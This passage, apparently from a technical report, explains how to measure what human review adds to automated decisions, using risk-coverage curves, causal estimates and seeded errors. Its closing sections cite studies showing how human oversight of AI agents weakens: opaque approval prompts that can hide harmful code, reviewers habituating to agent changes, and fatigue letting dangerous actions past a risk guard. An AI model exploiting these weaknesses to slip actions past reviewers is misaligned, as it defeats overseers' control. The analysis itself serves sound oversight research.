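None of the required accuracy figures measures how much good human review does. The template makes information on human reviewers' accuracy optional and has no field for how many of the software's mistakes reviewers corrected. It does include the number of full-time-equivalent moderators and a measure of how much rule-breaking content people see. Where applicable, companies must also estimate how many views such content gets before they act. These figures are rough counterparts of reviewer hours and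 harm, but the template does not connect them, so a reader can't work out how much exposure an hour of review prevented.

### When accuracy gives the right ranking

Accuracy ranks policies in the same order as harm averted per reviewer hour under certain conditions. Suppose every mistake does the same harm *h*, whether the system makes it or a reviewer does. The harm averted per reviewer hour is then:

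*h* × (mistakes without review − mistakes with review) / reviewer hours

If all the policies use the same number of hours and every mistake does the same harm, the policy that leaves the fewest mistakes has both the highest system accuracy and the highest harm averted per hour. For example, if every claim at the insurer were worth $10, the uncertainty-based policy would avert $525 a day, the routine and hybrid policies $38 each, and the stakes-based policy about $22. The policies rank in the same order by system accuracy. The same holds when claims differ in value, as long as the value is unrelated to which claims a policy selects and which ones reviewers get right.

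To compare policies by deferral accuracy, the insurer would first have to subtract the accuracy the system would have had on the same cases without review. The comparison would then be fair only if reviews took equally long. The hybrid policy improves accuracy by 9.5 points on the claims it escalates and the routine policy by 0.95 points, but a hybrid review takes ten times as long. If all claims had the same value, the two policies would therefore be equally good per reviewer hour.

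Some tasks nearly meet these conditions. In the wildlife photographs discussed earlier, mistaking one animal for another probably matters about equally in every picture, and no picture takes very long to check. For such tasks, counting mistakes is simpler and less open to dispute than estimating harm.

Accuracy can also help when stakes vary widely, if the organisation compares policies within a group of cases with similar stakes. Among the insurer's 1,000 large claims, all worth $1,000, the hybrid policy removes a net 3.8 mistakes a day and the stakes-based policy removes 2.2. The hybrid policy therefore has higher system accuracy on large claims and also averts more harm.

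## How should risk-coverage curves count errors of unequal cost?

A risk-coverage curve shows how a system's error rate changes as people review more or fewer cases, whereas an accuracy figure describes the system at only one level of staffing. The curve's horizontal axis is coverage, the share of cases that the system decides alone, and its vertical axis is selective risk, the error rate among those cases. The usual curve counts every mistake equally and leaves out reviewers' mistakes and time. Before using it to compare policies by harm averted per reviewer hour, an organisation has to weight each mistake by its harm and include the reviewers' mistakes and time.

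### Building the curve and its area

To draw the curve, sort the cases from the one the system is most confident about to the one it is least confident about. Let the system decide the first *k* cases, count its mistakes, *E*(*k*), and divide by *k*:

*R*(*k*) = *E*(*k*) / *k*

Repeating this for every *k* from 1 to the total number of cases, *N*, gives the whole curve. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is its average height:

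AURC = [*R*(1) + *R*(2) + … + *R*(*N*)] / *N*

A lower area is better. A system can lower it by making fewer mistakes or by being less confident about the mistakes it makes.

For the insurer with 10,000 claims a day, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 1% if the system decides only the routine claims. Adding the large claims it is confident about raises coverage to 89% and selective risk to 1.1%. Adding the large claims it is uncertain about raises these to 90% and 1.4%, and adding the borderline claims raises them to 100% and 4.2%. The AURC is about 1.2%. All claims within a group have the same confidence, so their order is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests confidence scores for image classifiers, handles such ties by using the risk expected under a random order.

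### Dividing by all cases

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk suits a single cut-off but not an average over many. At one cut-off, it is the chance that a decision is wrong, given that the system made it alone. A patient whose claim the system has just decided would want to know that. Someone comparing whole systems wants to know how often any case, including one that might have gone to a reviewer, ends in an uncaught mistake. Traub and colleagues therefore divide by all cases instead of the accepted ones, and call the result generalised risk:

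*G*(*k*) = *E*(*k*) / *N*

Its average over all values of *k* is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Three invented systems that each make ten decisions show the difference.

| System | Positions of its mistakes, most confident first | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st and 10th | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| B | 5th and 6th | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| C | 4th, 5th and 6th | 0.26 | 0.18 |

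Systems A and B each make two mistakes and rank them equally well. When each mistake is paired with each correct decision, the mistake has the lower confidence in half of the pairs. Yet B's AURC is half of A's. System C makes three mistakes and ranks them worse, since the mistake has the lower confidence in only 43% of pairs, but its AURC is still better than A's. A and B have the same AUGRC, and C has the worst.

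System A does badly on AURC because its most confident decision is wrong. Its selective risk is 100% after one decision, 50% after two and 33% after three, so a single mistake raises much of the curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight that AURC gives a mistake. The weight is −ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of cases in which the system is no more confident than it was in the mistaken one. A mistake in the middle of the ranking gets a weight of about 0.7, and one at the 99th percentile gets 4.6, more than six times as much. Under AUGRC, the weight is *q*, so the mistake at the 99th percentile counts only about twice as much as the one in the middle.

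Traub and colleagues compared the two measures on six datasets, using 13 ways of scoring confidence. Switching measures changed the top three methods on five of the six. On one set of small photographs, AURC gave a better score to a system that was both less accurate and worse at ranking its mistakes. The better system made 446 mistakes, and four very confident ones caused the first peaks in its curve. The photographs behind such confident mistakes were often ambiguous or mislabeled. An insurer could have the same problem if its auditors sometimes record the wrong answer for a routine claim.

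Later work has not settled on one measure. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues treat AURC as a legitimate reweighting of the error rate, and show that estimates from small samples are biased but approach the true value as the sample grows. Three of the same researchers were more critical in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026). They write that AURC puts extremely large weights on high-confidence cases, although the order of those cases usually means little. Their own training method ignores that order. *ShiftGuard* still reports AURC, but adds selective risk at four fixed levels of coverage.

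### From mistakes to harm averted

The first change is to weight each mistake by its harm, *h*. Generalised risk then becomes the harm per case from decisions the system makes alone:

harm per case = (sum of *h* over the mistakes among the first *k* cases) / *N*

Traub and colleagues' formula accepts any measure of error, so it can weight mistakes by cost instead of simply counting them. They also warn that varied error values may worsen AURC's overweighting of confident mistakes. For example, a confident mistake on a $1,000 claim would raise the left of the curve even more than one on a $10 claim.

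Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, divide the cost of a classifier's errors by the total cost at stake, instead of dividing the number of errors by the number of cases. A classifier of toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3%, but its errors accounted for only 1.8% of the total cost. Each comment's cost depended on how strongly people agreed about it, so the classifier mostly failed on comments that people also disagreed about. But agreement is a poor measure of harm, since everyone may recognise a mild insult while disagreeing about a veiled threat.

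A single cost-weighted figure can also hide where on the curve the harm occurs. The insurer's system gets 4.2% of claims wrong, and its mistakes cost 4.3% of the total value of the claims. These two rates are almost the same, but the borderline claims contain 300 of the 423 mistakes and only $3,000 of the $46,800 in harm.

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a cost-weighted curve for language models that also divides by all cases. They asked language models to judge how serious a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions would be, and checked some of these judgements against people's. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses points according to its seriousness, and an unnecessary refusal loses two. They show that the area under their curve can separate systems that accuracy and AURC cannot, and say Traub and colleagues only partly dealt with unequal costs.

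In their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the questions that had an answer, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but its area under the curve was slightly worse (0.730 against 0.735). Unequal costs only partly explain this result. Half the questions called for a refusal, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62% of those, compared with 80% for GPT-5. The only confidence score in the main comparison was whether a model answered or refused, so the comparison gives little evidence on how well finer scores rank costly mistakes.

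The second change is to add the harm that remains after review. With *c* again as the catch rate, *b* as the false overturn rate and the other symbols as before, the residual harm is:

(sum of *p* × *h* over unreviewed cases) + (sum of *p* × (1 − *c*) × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *h*′ over reviewed cases)

Subtracting this from the harm without review leaves the sum of *v*, the value of a review, over the reviewed cases. The table applies both changes to the insurer's claims, with the system sending its least confident decisions to review first.

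| Coverage | Uncaught mistakes in unreviewed claims | Harm from those mistakes | Residual harm, including reviewed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 423 | $46,800 | $46,800 |
| 90% | 123 | $43,800 | $45,050 |
| 89% | 98 | $18,800 | $35,550 |
| 80% | 80 | $800 | $29,970 |
| 0% | 0 | $0 | $29,210 |

The ordinary curve counts no errors in cases sent to a reviewer, so its error count falls to zero when people review everything. The insurer's reviewers would still leave $29,210 of harm, about 62% of the original total. This figure depends heavily on the reviewers' catch and false overturn rates.

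The third change is to replace coverage with reviewer hours, because equal coverage can mean very different amounts of work. If *A*(*T*) is the harm averted in *T* hours, then:

*A*(*T*) = sum of *v* over the cases that the team reviews in *T* hours

Harm averted per reviewer hour is *A*(*T*) / *T*, the slope of a straight line from the start of the curve to the point at *T*. The slope of the curve at that point is the harm that one more hour would avert. Muric and Minton drew a similar curve of performance against the number of cases reviewed, which also had regions where extra review brought little benefit, but they gave every review the same cost.

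The hybrid policy ranks by value per minute, which gives the highest curve or very nearly the highest. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to allocate any costly intervention, ranking people by estimated gain divided by cost.

The organisation usually doesn't know in advance exactly how long a review will take. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues, 2021) shows that the organisation should divide the expected benefit by the expected cost, which here is review time. Averaging the benefit per hour of individual cases would give the wrong answer, as it would for a policy's overall score.

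### The insurer's full curve

Each policy produces its own curve. The uncertainty-based policy reviews the borderline claims first, then the large and uncertain ones, then the large and confident ones. The stakes-based policy reviews the large claims in order of arrival, and we assume it then reviews the $10 claims the same way.

| Reviewer hours a day | Hybrid | Stakes-based | Uncertainty-based |
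|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3,800 | $2,154 | $525 |
| 50 | $9,500 | $5,386 | $1,313 |
| About 67 | $10,533 | $7,181 | $1,750 |
| About 117 | $13,633 | $12,567 | $11,250 |
| 140 | $15,080 | $15,080 | $12,697 |
| About 207 | $16,830 | $15,439 | $16,830 |
| About 607, enough for every claim | $17,590 | $17,590 | $17,590 |

The hybrid curve is steepest at the start and flattens at 50, 140 and about 207 hours, when the team finishes one group of claims and moves on to a less valuable one. The uncertainty-based curve rises slowly for the first 67 hours, then steeply when the team reaches the large claims.

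The choice of policy matters most when reviewer time is scarce. With 20 hours, the hybrid policy averts about seven times as much harm as the uncertainty-based policy. With 117 hours it averts about a fifth more, and at 207 hours the two are equal because both have covered everything except the routine claims. In dollars, the gap is largest at about 67 hours, at almost $8,800 a day. An insurer with 207 reviewer hours gains nothing from better routing, but it could avert most of the same harm with far fewer hours.

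As before, at $40 per reviewer hour, the hybrid team should stop at 140 hours. The insurer would then avert $15,080 of harm for $5,600 in wages, a net gain of $9,480.

The same stopping rule fails for the uncertainty-based policy. Its first 67 hours avert only $26.25 of harm each, so a manager who tried a few hours and compared the result with the wage would cancel the reviews. But if the team continued to 207 hours, it would avert $16,830 of harm for about $8,267 in wages, a net gain of about $8,563. Stopping when the next hour would avert less harm than its wage works only if the harm averted per hour keeps falling, as it does when a team reviews its most valuable cases first.

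### Ranking cases by the effect of review

Researchers in causal inference, which studies the effects of interventions, use similar curves to decide whom to treat when they cannot treat everyone. For an escalation policy, the treatment is a review, and *v* is its effect on a case.

Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start with the targeting operator characteristic (TOC). For the top share *u* of a ranking, it is:

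TOC(*u*) = average effect in the top share *u* − average effect over all cases

The average review at the insurer averts $1.76 of harm. In the top 10% of the hybrid ranking, the average is $15.08, so the TOC is $13.32. The top 10% of the uncertainty-based ranking consists of the borderline claims, where the average is $1.75, so the TOC is about −$0.01, which means that reviewing these claims averts slightly less harm than reviewing a random tenth.

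In medicine, too, the people at highest risk may not benefit most, because a patient can be too sick for a treatment to help. Yadlowsky and colleagues note that ranking by risk can still be sensible, because organisations often have much more data on risk than on treatment effects. Their methods score rankings by risk and rankings by treatment effect on the same scale. They found no significant evidence that benefit varied between patients in two trials of blood pressure treatment, but they found robust evidence in a large marketing trial that some advertising campaigns worked better on some people than on others.

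A rank-weighted average treatment effect (RATE) summarises the TOC in one number:

RATE = average of *α*(*u*) × TOC(*u*) over all *u* from 0 to 1

The weight *α*(*u*) determines which parts of the ranking matter most. Setting it to 1 everywhere gives the area under the TOC curve (AUTOC), which weights the first cases in the ranking heavily. Setting it to *u* gives the Qini coefficient, which treats the beginning and end of the ranking symmetrically.

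AUTOC differs from the Qini coefficient in much the same way that AURC differs from AUGRC. AUTOC averages over the treated cases, while the Qini coefficient divides their total by the number of all cases. AUTOC's weights contain the same logarithm as AURC's, but AURC gives the most weight to confident decisions that would rarely go to a reviewer, while AUTOC gives it to the cases a small team would review first. An organisation with few reviewers may want that weighting.

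The Qini curve plots total benefit against the share of cases treated. Kalashnov and colleagues put cost on the horizontal axis instead, which makes it the same kind of curve as *A*(*T*). They give the example of a hospital with too few intensive care beds. One type of patient gains 10 percentage points in survival but needs a bed for 20 days, while another gains 5 points and needs one for 5 days. Ranking by benefit alone favours the first type, but a hospital with 100 beds saves twice as many lives a day by giving them to the second.

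They also define "lift" as the gain from a ranking minus the gain from random review on the same budget. Random review at the insurer averts about $29 of harm an hour, or $580 in 20 hours, so the lift is about $3,220 for the hybrid policy, $1,574 for the stakes-based policy and −$55 for the uncertainty-based policy.

*Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the curve to several treatments with different costs. An insurer could use this to choose between a quick check and a full review. Suppose a 10-minute check of a large and uncertain claim averts $40, and another 20 minutes of work raises that to the full $95. The check averts $240 an hour and the extra work $165 an hour. With 20 hours, the team should check all 100 claims and fully review only ten. This averts $4,550, compared with $3,800 if every review is a full one.

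These methods estimate *v* best from experiments that assign the treatment at random. They can also use ordinary records if treated and untreated cases with the same recorded features are comparable. If an escalation policy always reviews one kind of case and never another, its records don't contain both treated and untreated cases of either kind to compare.

### When a single area misleads

The insurer's stakes-based and uncertainty-based curves cross at about 182 hours. Averaged over the full 607 hours, the stakes-based curve is slightly higher, at about $14,305 against $14,062. But a team with 200 hours would avert about $1,000 more a day with the uncertainty-based policy. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same problem in medical classification, where a policy that is best at 50–70% coverage but worse at 80% can have a good area under the curve and still be a poor choice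 for a clinic that operates at 80%.

The area under the curve can also make very different policies look alike. With 20 reviewer hours, the stakes-based policy averts four times as much harm as the uncertainty-based one, yet their areas differ by less than 2%. The areas are close because most of the horizontal axis covers staffing levels at which the team has already handled almost all the valuable cases. At a wage of $40, the insurer would never pay for that much staffing.

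*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* shows that AURC estimates a system's average selective risk if its target coverage is picked uniformly at random. An organisation with a fixed team has no use for that average. One whose staffing varies within known limits can average over that range only, much as Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverage levels are irrelevant. Between 10 and 30 hours, the insurer's average is $3,800 for the hybrid policy, $2,154 for the stakes-based policy and $525 for the uncertainty-based policy.

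Areas from different publications may not be comparable either. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that its way of normalising AURC gives slightly larger values than some other definitions. Its result also depends on whether researchers pool predictions from several test sets before drawing the curve or average the separate areas.

A single area under the curve is useful for developing a general method that organisations with different staffing will use. An organisation that knows how many reviewer hours it has should report the harm averted at that number, with an uncertainty interval. It can calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its own cases, ranking each sample again, filling the available hours and recording the harm averted. In Sverdrup and colleagues' simulations, with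 samples of 1,000 to 10,000 cases, intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 93% to 96% of the time.

The interval can be very wide when a few large claims account for most of the harm. Each hybrid review at the insurer has a 12.5% chance of preventing $1,000 of harm, a 3% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, and otherwise changes nothing. Even if the insurer later learned the right answer to every reviewed claim, one day's 40 reviews would give a 95% interval of roughly −$47 to $427 an hour. After 100 days, the interval would be about $166 to $214. To compare two policies, the insurer should calculate the difference between them in each bootstrap sample, because the policies may review many of the same claims, and chance would then affect both results in similar ways.

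## How many errors did reviewers correct that would otherwise have stood?

The number of overrides, or decisions that reviewers change, overstates how many errors they correct, because some overrides turn a right decision into a wrong one. Under the hybrid policy, the second insurer's team reviews 40 large and uncertain claims a day. The system gets ten of them wrong, and reviewers correct five of those. They also override an average of 1.2 of the 30 right decisions. They therefore make 6.2 overrides a day but remove a net 3.8 errors.

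An insurer that counted every override as a correction would credit this policy with $310 of harm averted per reviewer hour instead of $190. Over 100 days of 20 reviewer hours each, the size of this overstatement also differs between policies.

| Policy | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Net corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims first | 380 | 380 | 0 | 380 |
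| Stakes-based | 553 | 384 | 169 | 215 |
| Uncertainty-based | 7,350 | 6,300 | 1,050 | 5,250 |
| Hybrid | 620 | 500 | 120 | 380 |

The stakes-based team makes far more overrides than the routine team but removes far fewer mistakes, because almost a third of its overrides are wrong. If the insurer counted overrides, the stakes-based policy's score would rise from about $108 an hour to about $277, and most of the hybrid policy's advantage would disappear.

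Some of the corrected errors would have been found without review. If a patient would have appealed a wrong refusal and won, the reviewer corrected it sooner but did not change the final decision. The insurer needs to know what would have happened to each claim without review.

### Comparing two possible outcomes

Palomba and colleagues treat this as a causal inference problem, using the standard potential outcomes framework. Each case has two potential outcomes. *T*(0) is 1 if the system's own decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *T*(1) is defined the same way for the decision after a person takes over. The effect of deferring the case is *T*(1) − *T*(0), which is 1 for a corrected error, −1 for a correct decision wrongly overturned, and 0 if the system and the person are both right or both wrong.

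Researchers can usually observe only one potential outcome. For example, they can't see how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Deferring systems are easier to study because the software can produce an answer even for a case that a person decides. If the organisation keeps that answer and later learns the correct one, it can tell for each deferred case whether the person was right and whether the software would have been.

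The average effect on deferred cases is the improvement from review discussed earlier, which was 9.5 points for the hybrid policy.

Research on deferring systems usually reports the gain in system accuracy instead. Palomba and colleagues prove that this gain equals the average effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred. Suppose the system defers *m* of *n* cases.

Accuracy with deferral = (right system decisions on kept cases + right human decisions on deferred cases) / *n*

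Accuracy without deferral = (right system decisions on kept cases + right system decisions on deferred cases) / *n*

The kept cases contribute equally to both lines, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other. What remains is the number of extra right decisions on deferred cases, divided by *n*. That number is *m* times the average effect, so:

gain in system accuracy = (*m* / *n*) × average effect on deferred cases

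The hybrid policy defers 0.4% of claims, so its 9.5-point effect raises system accuracy by only 0.038 points. A manager who saw only the smaller figure might conclude that reviewers achieve almost nothing. An organisation that knows its accuracy with and without deferral can calculate the effect by dividing the difference by the share deferred, even if it did not keep the system's answer to each case. Palomba and colleagues note that their results extend to outcomes other than correctness. If *T* measures harm, the average effect at the insurer is the $95 of harm that each hybrid review averts.

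### Hate speech, galaxies and X-rays

Palomba and colleagues tested seven systems that defer cases to people, using one synthetic and four real datasets and varying the share deferred. On about 25,000 texts labelled for hate speech and offensive language, having people decide every text raised the most accurate system's accuracy by an average of 1.9 points. When people decided only the tenth of texts that the system ranked highest for deferral, accuracy on those texts rose by 29.5 points.

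By the formula above, deferring a tenth of the texts to people raised system accuracy by about 2.95 points. Deferring all of them would have taken ten times the work and raised accuracy by less. Human answers must therefore have lowered accuracy on the other nine-tenths, by an average of about 1.2 points.

The task in the galaxy dataset is to decide whether a photograph shows a smooth galaxy. When coverage was below 70%, so that people received more than 30% of the images, they lowered accuracy on those images on average. At 80% and 90% coverage they raised it by 6.8 and 9.6 points, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the hundreds of tests in the paper. Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral would not improve on full automation seems too strong, since each gain would have been significant at the usual 5% level if tested alone, and the data don't settle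 whether a small amount of deferral helps.

The chest X-ray task was to find airspace opacities, which are cloudy areas in the lungs. Deferral produced significant gains for men when coverage was above 30%, peaking at 26.2 points at 80% coverage. The gains for women were smaller, and none was significant. This difference in significance is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that women gained nothing or that the effects differ between men and women. The test set had only about 880 X-rays, so at 80% coverage people decided about 176, split between men and women.

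In these three datasets, the "human" answer came from one of the item's annotators, picked at random. For the galaxies, the correct answer was the majority view of 30 annotators, including the one picked. Nobody reviewed the system's decisions, so the experiments estimate what happens when a person's independent answer replaces the system's. The effect could be smaller at the insurer, where reviewers may anchor on the system's decision.

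### When the system's answers are hidden

Sometimes an evaluator can't see what the system would have decided on the deferred cases. A vendor may refuse to disclose those decisions during an audit, or the software may be costly to run. Palomba and colleagues suggest a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it.

Suppose a system scores each claim from 0 to 100, decides those below 70 itself, and escalates the rest to a reviewer. Claims scoring 69 and 71 should be nearly alike except in whether the system or a reviewer decides them. The evaluator fits one line to the accuracy of decisions below the cut-off and another to the accuracy of those above it, giving more weight to claims near the cut-off. If the lines reach 80% and 88% at the cut-off, review improves accuracy there by 8 points.

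That estimate doesn't measure how much reviewers help on claims scoring 95, where they might correct many more errors or might do badly because the claims are hard for everyone. It is more useful for deciding whether to move the cut-off. If the estimate is positive, sending slightly more cases to people would raise accuracy. An estimate of zero isn't evidence that review is worthless, because the cut-off may already be in the best place for accuracy.

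The method assumes that the accuracy of both the system and the reviewers changes smoothly around the cut-off. Reviewers could break this assumption by trying harder on cases they know the system has deferred. Palomba and colleagues cite the wildlife photograph study discussed earlier, which found that telling people about a deferral made them more accurate on photographs the software would have got right, with no significant change on those it would have got wrong. The message seems to have reduced false overturns without clearly improving the catch rate.

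An evaluator can't test the assumption directly but can look for signs that it is false. If cases cluster on one side of the cut-off, staff may have adjusted scores to avoid or obtain a review. Another warning sign is a jump in accuracy at a made-up cut-off, where the decision-maker doesn't change. The galaxy data failed both kinds of check, partly because the scores bunched around one value. On the real datasets, most of the estimates at the cut-off were not significant, in part because few cases were close to it.

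Two cut-offs let an evaluator learn about a wider range of cases than one. If one of the insurer's offices reviewed claims scoring 70 or more and another reviewed claims scoring 85 or more, only the first office would review claims scoring between 70 and 85. The comparison would need similar reviewers in both offices and further assumptions about how accuracy varies with the score.

Another approach is to make the deferral decision partly random. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, estimate how well a classifier would have done if it had never been allowed to abstain. This is impossible if the classifier always abstains on certain inputs, because its hidden answers there could be arbitrarily bad. If every input has at least a small chance of getting an answer, evaluators can weight the visible answers to represent the hidden ones. An answer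 with a 5% chance of being visible, for example, would count 20 times.

Those heavy weights make the estimate noisy, so Choe and colleagues combine them with a model that predicts how good the hidden answers are. In simulations with 2,000 cases, the combined method's intervals were about half as wide as those from weighting alone and missed the true value 5% of the time, as intended. Intervals from prediction alone missed it 91% of the time. The researchers propose that auditors require vendors to supply classifiers that have at least a small chance of answering each case.

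Palomba and colleagues object that random deferral is impractical or unethical when a person is supposed to take the difficult cases. For example, a hospital could hardly choose at random to let software assess a suspected tumour when a doctor is free to look at it. The objection is much weaker where the team is too small to review every eligible case, because many cases will go without a reviewer anyway.

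### Logging answers and reviewing them blind

At the insurer, the simplest step is to save the system's decision, the software version and the time before a reviewer opens the claim. A record made afterwards may contain the reviewer's changes or a newer version's decision. Logging takes almost no effort, but it only identifies the overrides, so someone still has to determine which ones were right.

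To count net corrections, the insurer needs an independent verdict only on the decisions that reviewers override. A confirmed decision doesn't change, so it doesn't affect the total, whether it was right or wrong. On an average day, the hybrid team would have to check about six claims instead of 40. Measuring the catch rate takes more work, because the five errors that reviewers miss are among the roughly 34 decisions they confirm.

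The second reviewer should see neither the system's decision nor the first reviewer's. If second reviewers know the first reviewer's decision and tend to agree with it, they will approve some wrong overrides and the insurer will overestimate its net corrections. The insurer should also mix in some confirmed decisions, because a batch containing only overrides would reveal that the first reviewer had disagreed with the system.

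A blind second reviewer's mistakes shrink the measured net benefit of overrides if they are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Suppose the second reviewer is right about 90% of the overrides. That reviewer endorses 4.5 of the five true corrections and 0.12 of the 1.2 wrong overturns, and rejects the rest. The insurer would then count 4.62 corrections and 1.58 wrong overturns, for a net of 3.04 instead of 3.8. A wrong overturn will still count as a correction if both reviewers make the same mistake.

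Later events can provide a check on decisions that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied an English screening programme in which two experts independently examine each woman's mammograms. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 had cancers found through symptoms within three years. Another expert looking at the original images might also have missed many of those later cancers. But follow-up is slow, and some of the cancers may have developed after the screening.

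### Seeding known errors

An organisation can also measure the catch rate by giving reviewers mistakes it already knows about. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the system records whether they spotted the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many European airports retrain screeners who score too low.

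In a study at one airport, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they found a visible flaw or an implausible scene in 34% of them. Some threats appeared to pass through another object, and some lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of a bag.

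If artificial threats are easier to notice, the 88% overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The gap between the two figures is a reason to check seeded scores against more realistic tests, though it doesn't measure the bias, because the figures come from different settings.

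The insurer could take old claims whose correct answers it knows, attach wrong decisions and slip them into the queue. If those errors were too obvious and reviewers caught 70% of them instead of 50%, the insurer would estimate a net 5.8 corrections a day instead of 3.8 and report $290 of harm averted per hour instead of $190. It would also have to add some claims with correct decisions to measure the false overturn rate.

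Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and that projected images make threats more common and give screeners frequent feedback. Airports keep these benefits because they seed continuously. If an insurer seeded errors for only one month, its catch rate might fall afterwards.

The test also takes reviewers' time. If reviewers catch 50% of errors, a test with 100 seeded errors would estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points. Reviewing them would take 50 hours, or one hour a day for 50 days. A team that reviewed shorter claims could do the same test much faster.

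### Drawing lots among eligible cases

Random assignment is the most direct way to find out what would have happened without review. The insurer has 100 large and uncertain claims a day and time to review only 40, so it can choose the 40 by lottery. After establishing the right answers for both groups, it should find that about 15.5% of the final decisions are wrong in the reviewed group and 25% in the unreviewed group, a difference of 9.5 percentage points due to review.

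If the insurer waits until appeals are over, the comparison also accounts for errors that patients would have got corrected themselves. A log of the system's answers can't account for those errors. Whoever establishes the right answers should use the same method for both groups, without knowing which claims were reviewed.

In the invented example, the lottery does no harm because all 100 claims are equally worth reviewing. Real claims would have different scores, and a lottery would sometimes pass over a higher-scoring claim for a lower-scoring one. The insurer could limit the loss by reviewing its highest-scoring claims as usual and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off, but the result would then apply only to the claims in the lottery.

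After 25 days, the lottery would estimate the 9.5-point effect to within about 3.1 points either way. Comparing the logged and final decisions on the same 1,000 reviewed claims would narrow that margin to about 2.4 points, because it avoids the chance differences between a lottery's two groups. An insurer could use logging for its routine reports and run an occasional lottery to check them.

### Why a catch rate may not carry over

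A catch rate measured under one policy can be wrong for another, even if the same people do the reviewing. Some kinds of claims are harder to review than others, so the average catch rate depends on the mix of cases. Measuring the rate separately for each kind of claim only partly fixes this, because reviewers may treat the same claim differently when the rest of their queue changes.

The share of cases that contain an error may affect how often reviewers change the system's decisions. Under the hybrid policy, the system is wrong about one in four of the claims that reviewers see. Under the stakes-based policy, it is wrong about one in 23. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that the frequency of threats in a simulated baggage-screening task changed how readily screeners reported one. If errors become rare, reviewers may expect the system to be right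 and change fewer of its decisions, which would lower both the catch rate and the false overturn rate.

Suppose large and uncertain claims moved into the stakes-based queue, and reviewers' catch rate on them fell from 50% to 40% while their false overturn rate fell from 4% to 2%. The average effect would drop from 9.5 points to 8.5. A forecast based on the old rates would overstate the new policy's benefit, even though reviewers would wrongly overturn fewer correct decisions.

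Catch rates also depend on what reviewers can see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands. In 31 of the reports, users had to approve an action without useful information about it. The prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files, so a user who approved a routine-looking request could authorise harmful code hidden in a script. A reviewer who catches most dangerous actions when the consequences are visible might catch very few from such a prompt.

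Experience with a system can change reviewers too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studies people who review code changes proposed by AI agents. Their approval rate was 14.5 points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Proposed changes did not get smaller over the period, and approval of changes written by people fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Approval rates alone can't show that reviewers missed more errors, though the title describes the rise as declining scrutiny. Reviewers may have learned which changes were safe, or the agents' work may have improved in ways that size doesn't measure.

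### Fatigue and workload

The causal framework assumes that reviewing one case does not change the result for another. Fatigue would violate that assumption, because each extra escalation would make the reviewer worse at the cases that follow. A policy that escalates more cases could then correct fewer errors.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions by AI coding agents, weighted towards difficult ones. A software guard scores each action for risk and either allows it or escalates it. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum after 65 reviews.

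| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. With a capacity of 25, about 35 of these get through at the best escalation rate, and about 47 get through if the guard escalates everything. But the guard should block only 31 of the 83. The other 52 needed approval, and letting one of them through may do no harm.

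Turan acknowledges that the advantage of escalating less follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The study had no human participants. Turan alone supplied the labels, and the three reviewers who disagreed about which actions were risky were language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict characters. The simulated reviewer never recovers by taking a break and never blocks a safe action by mistake.

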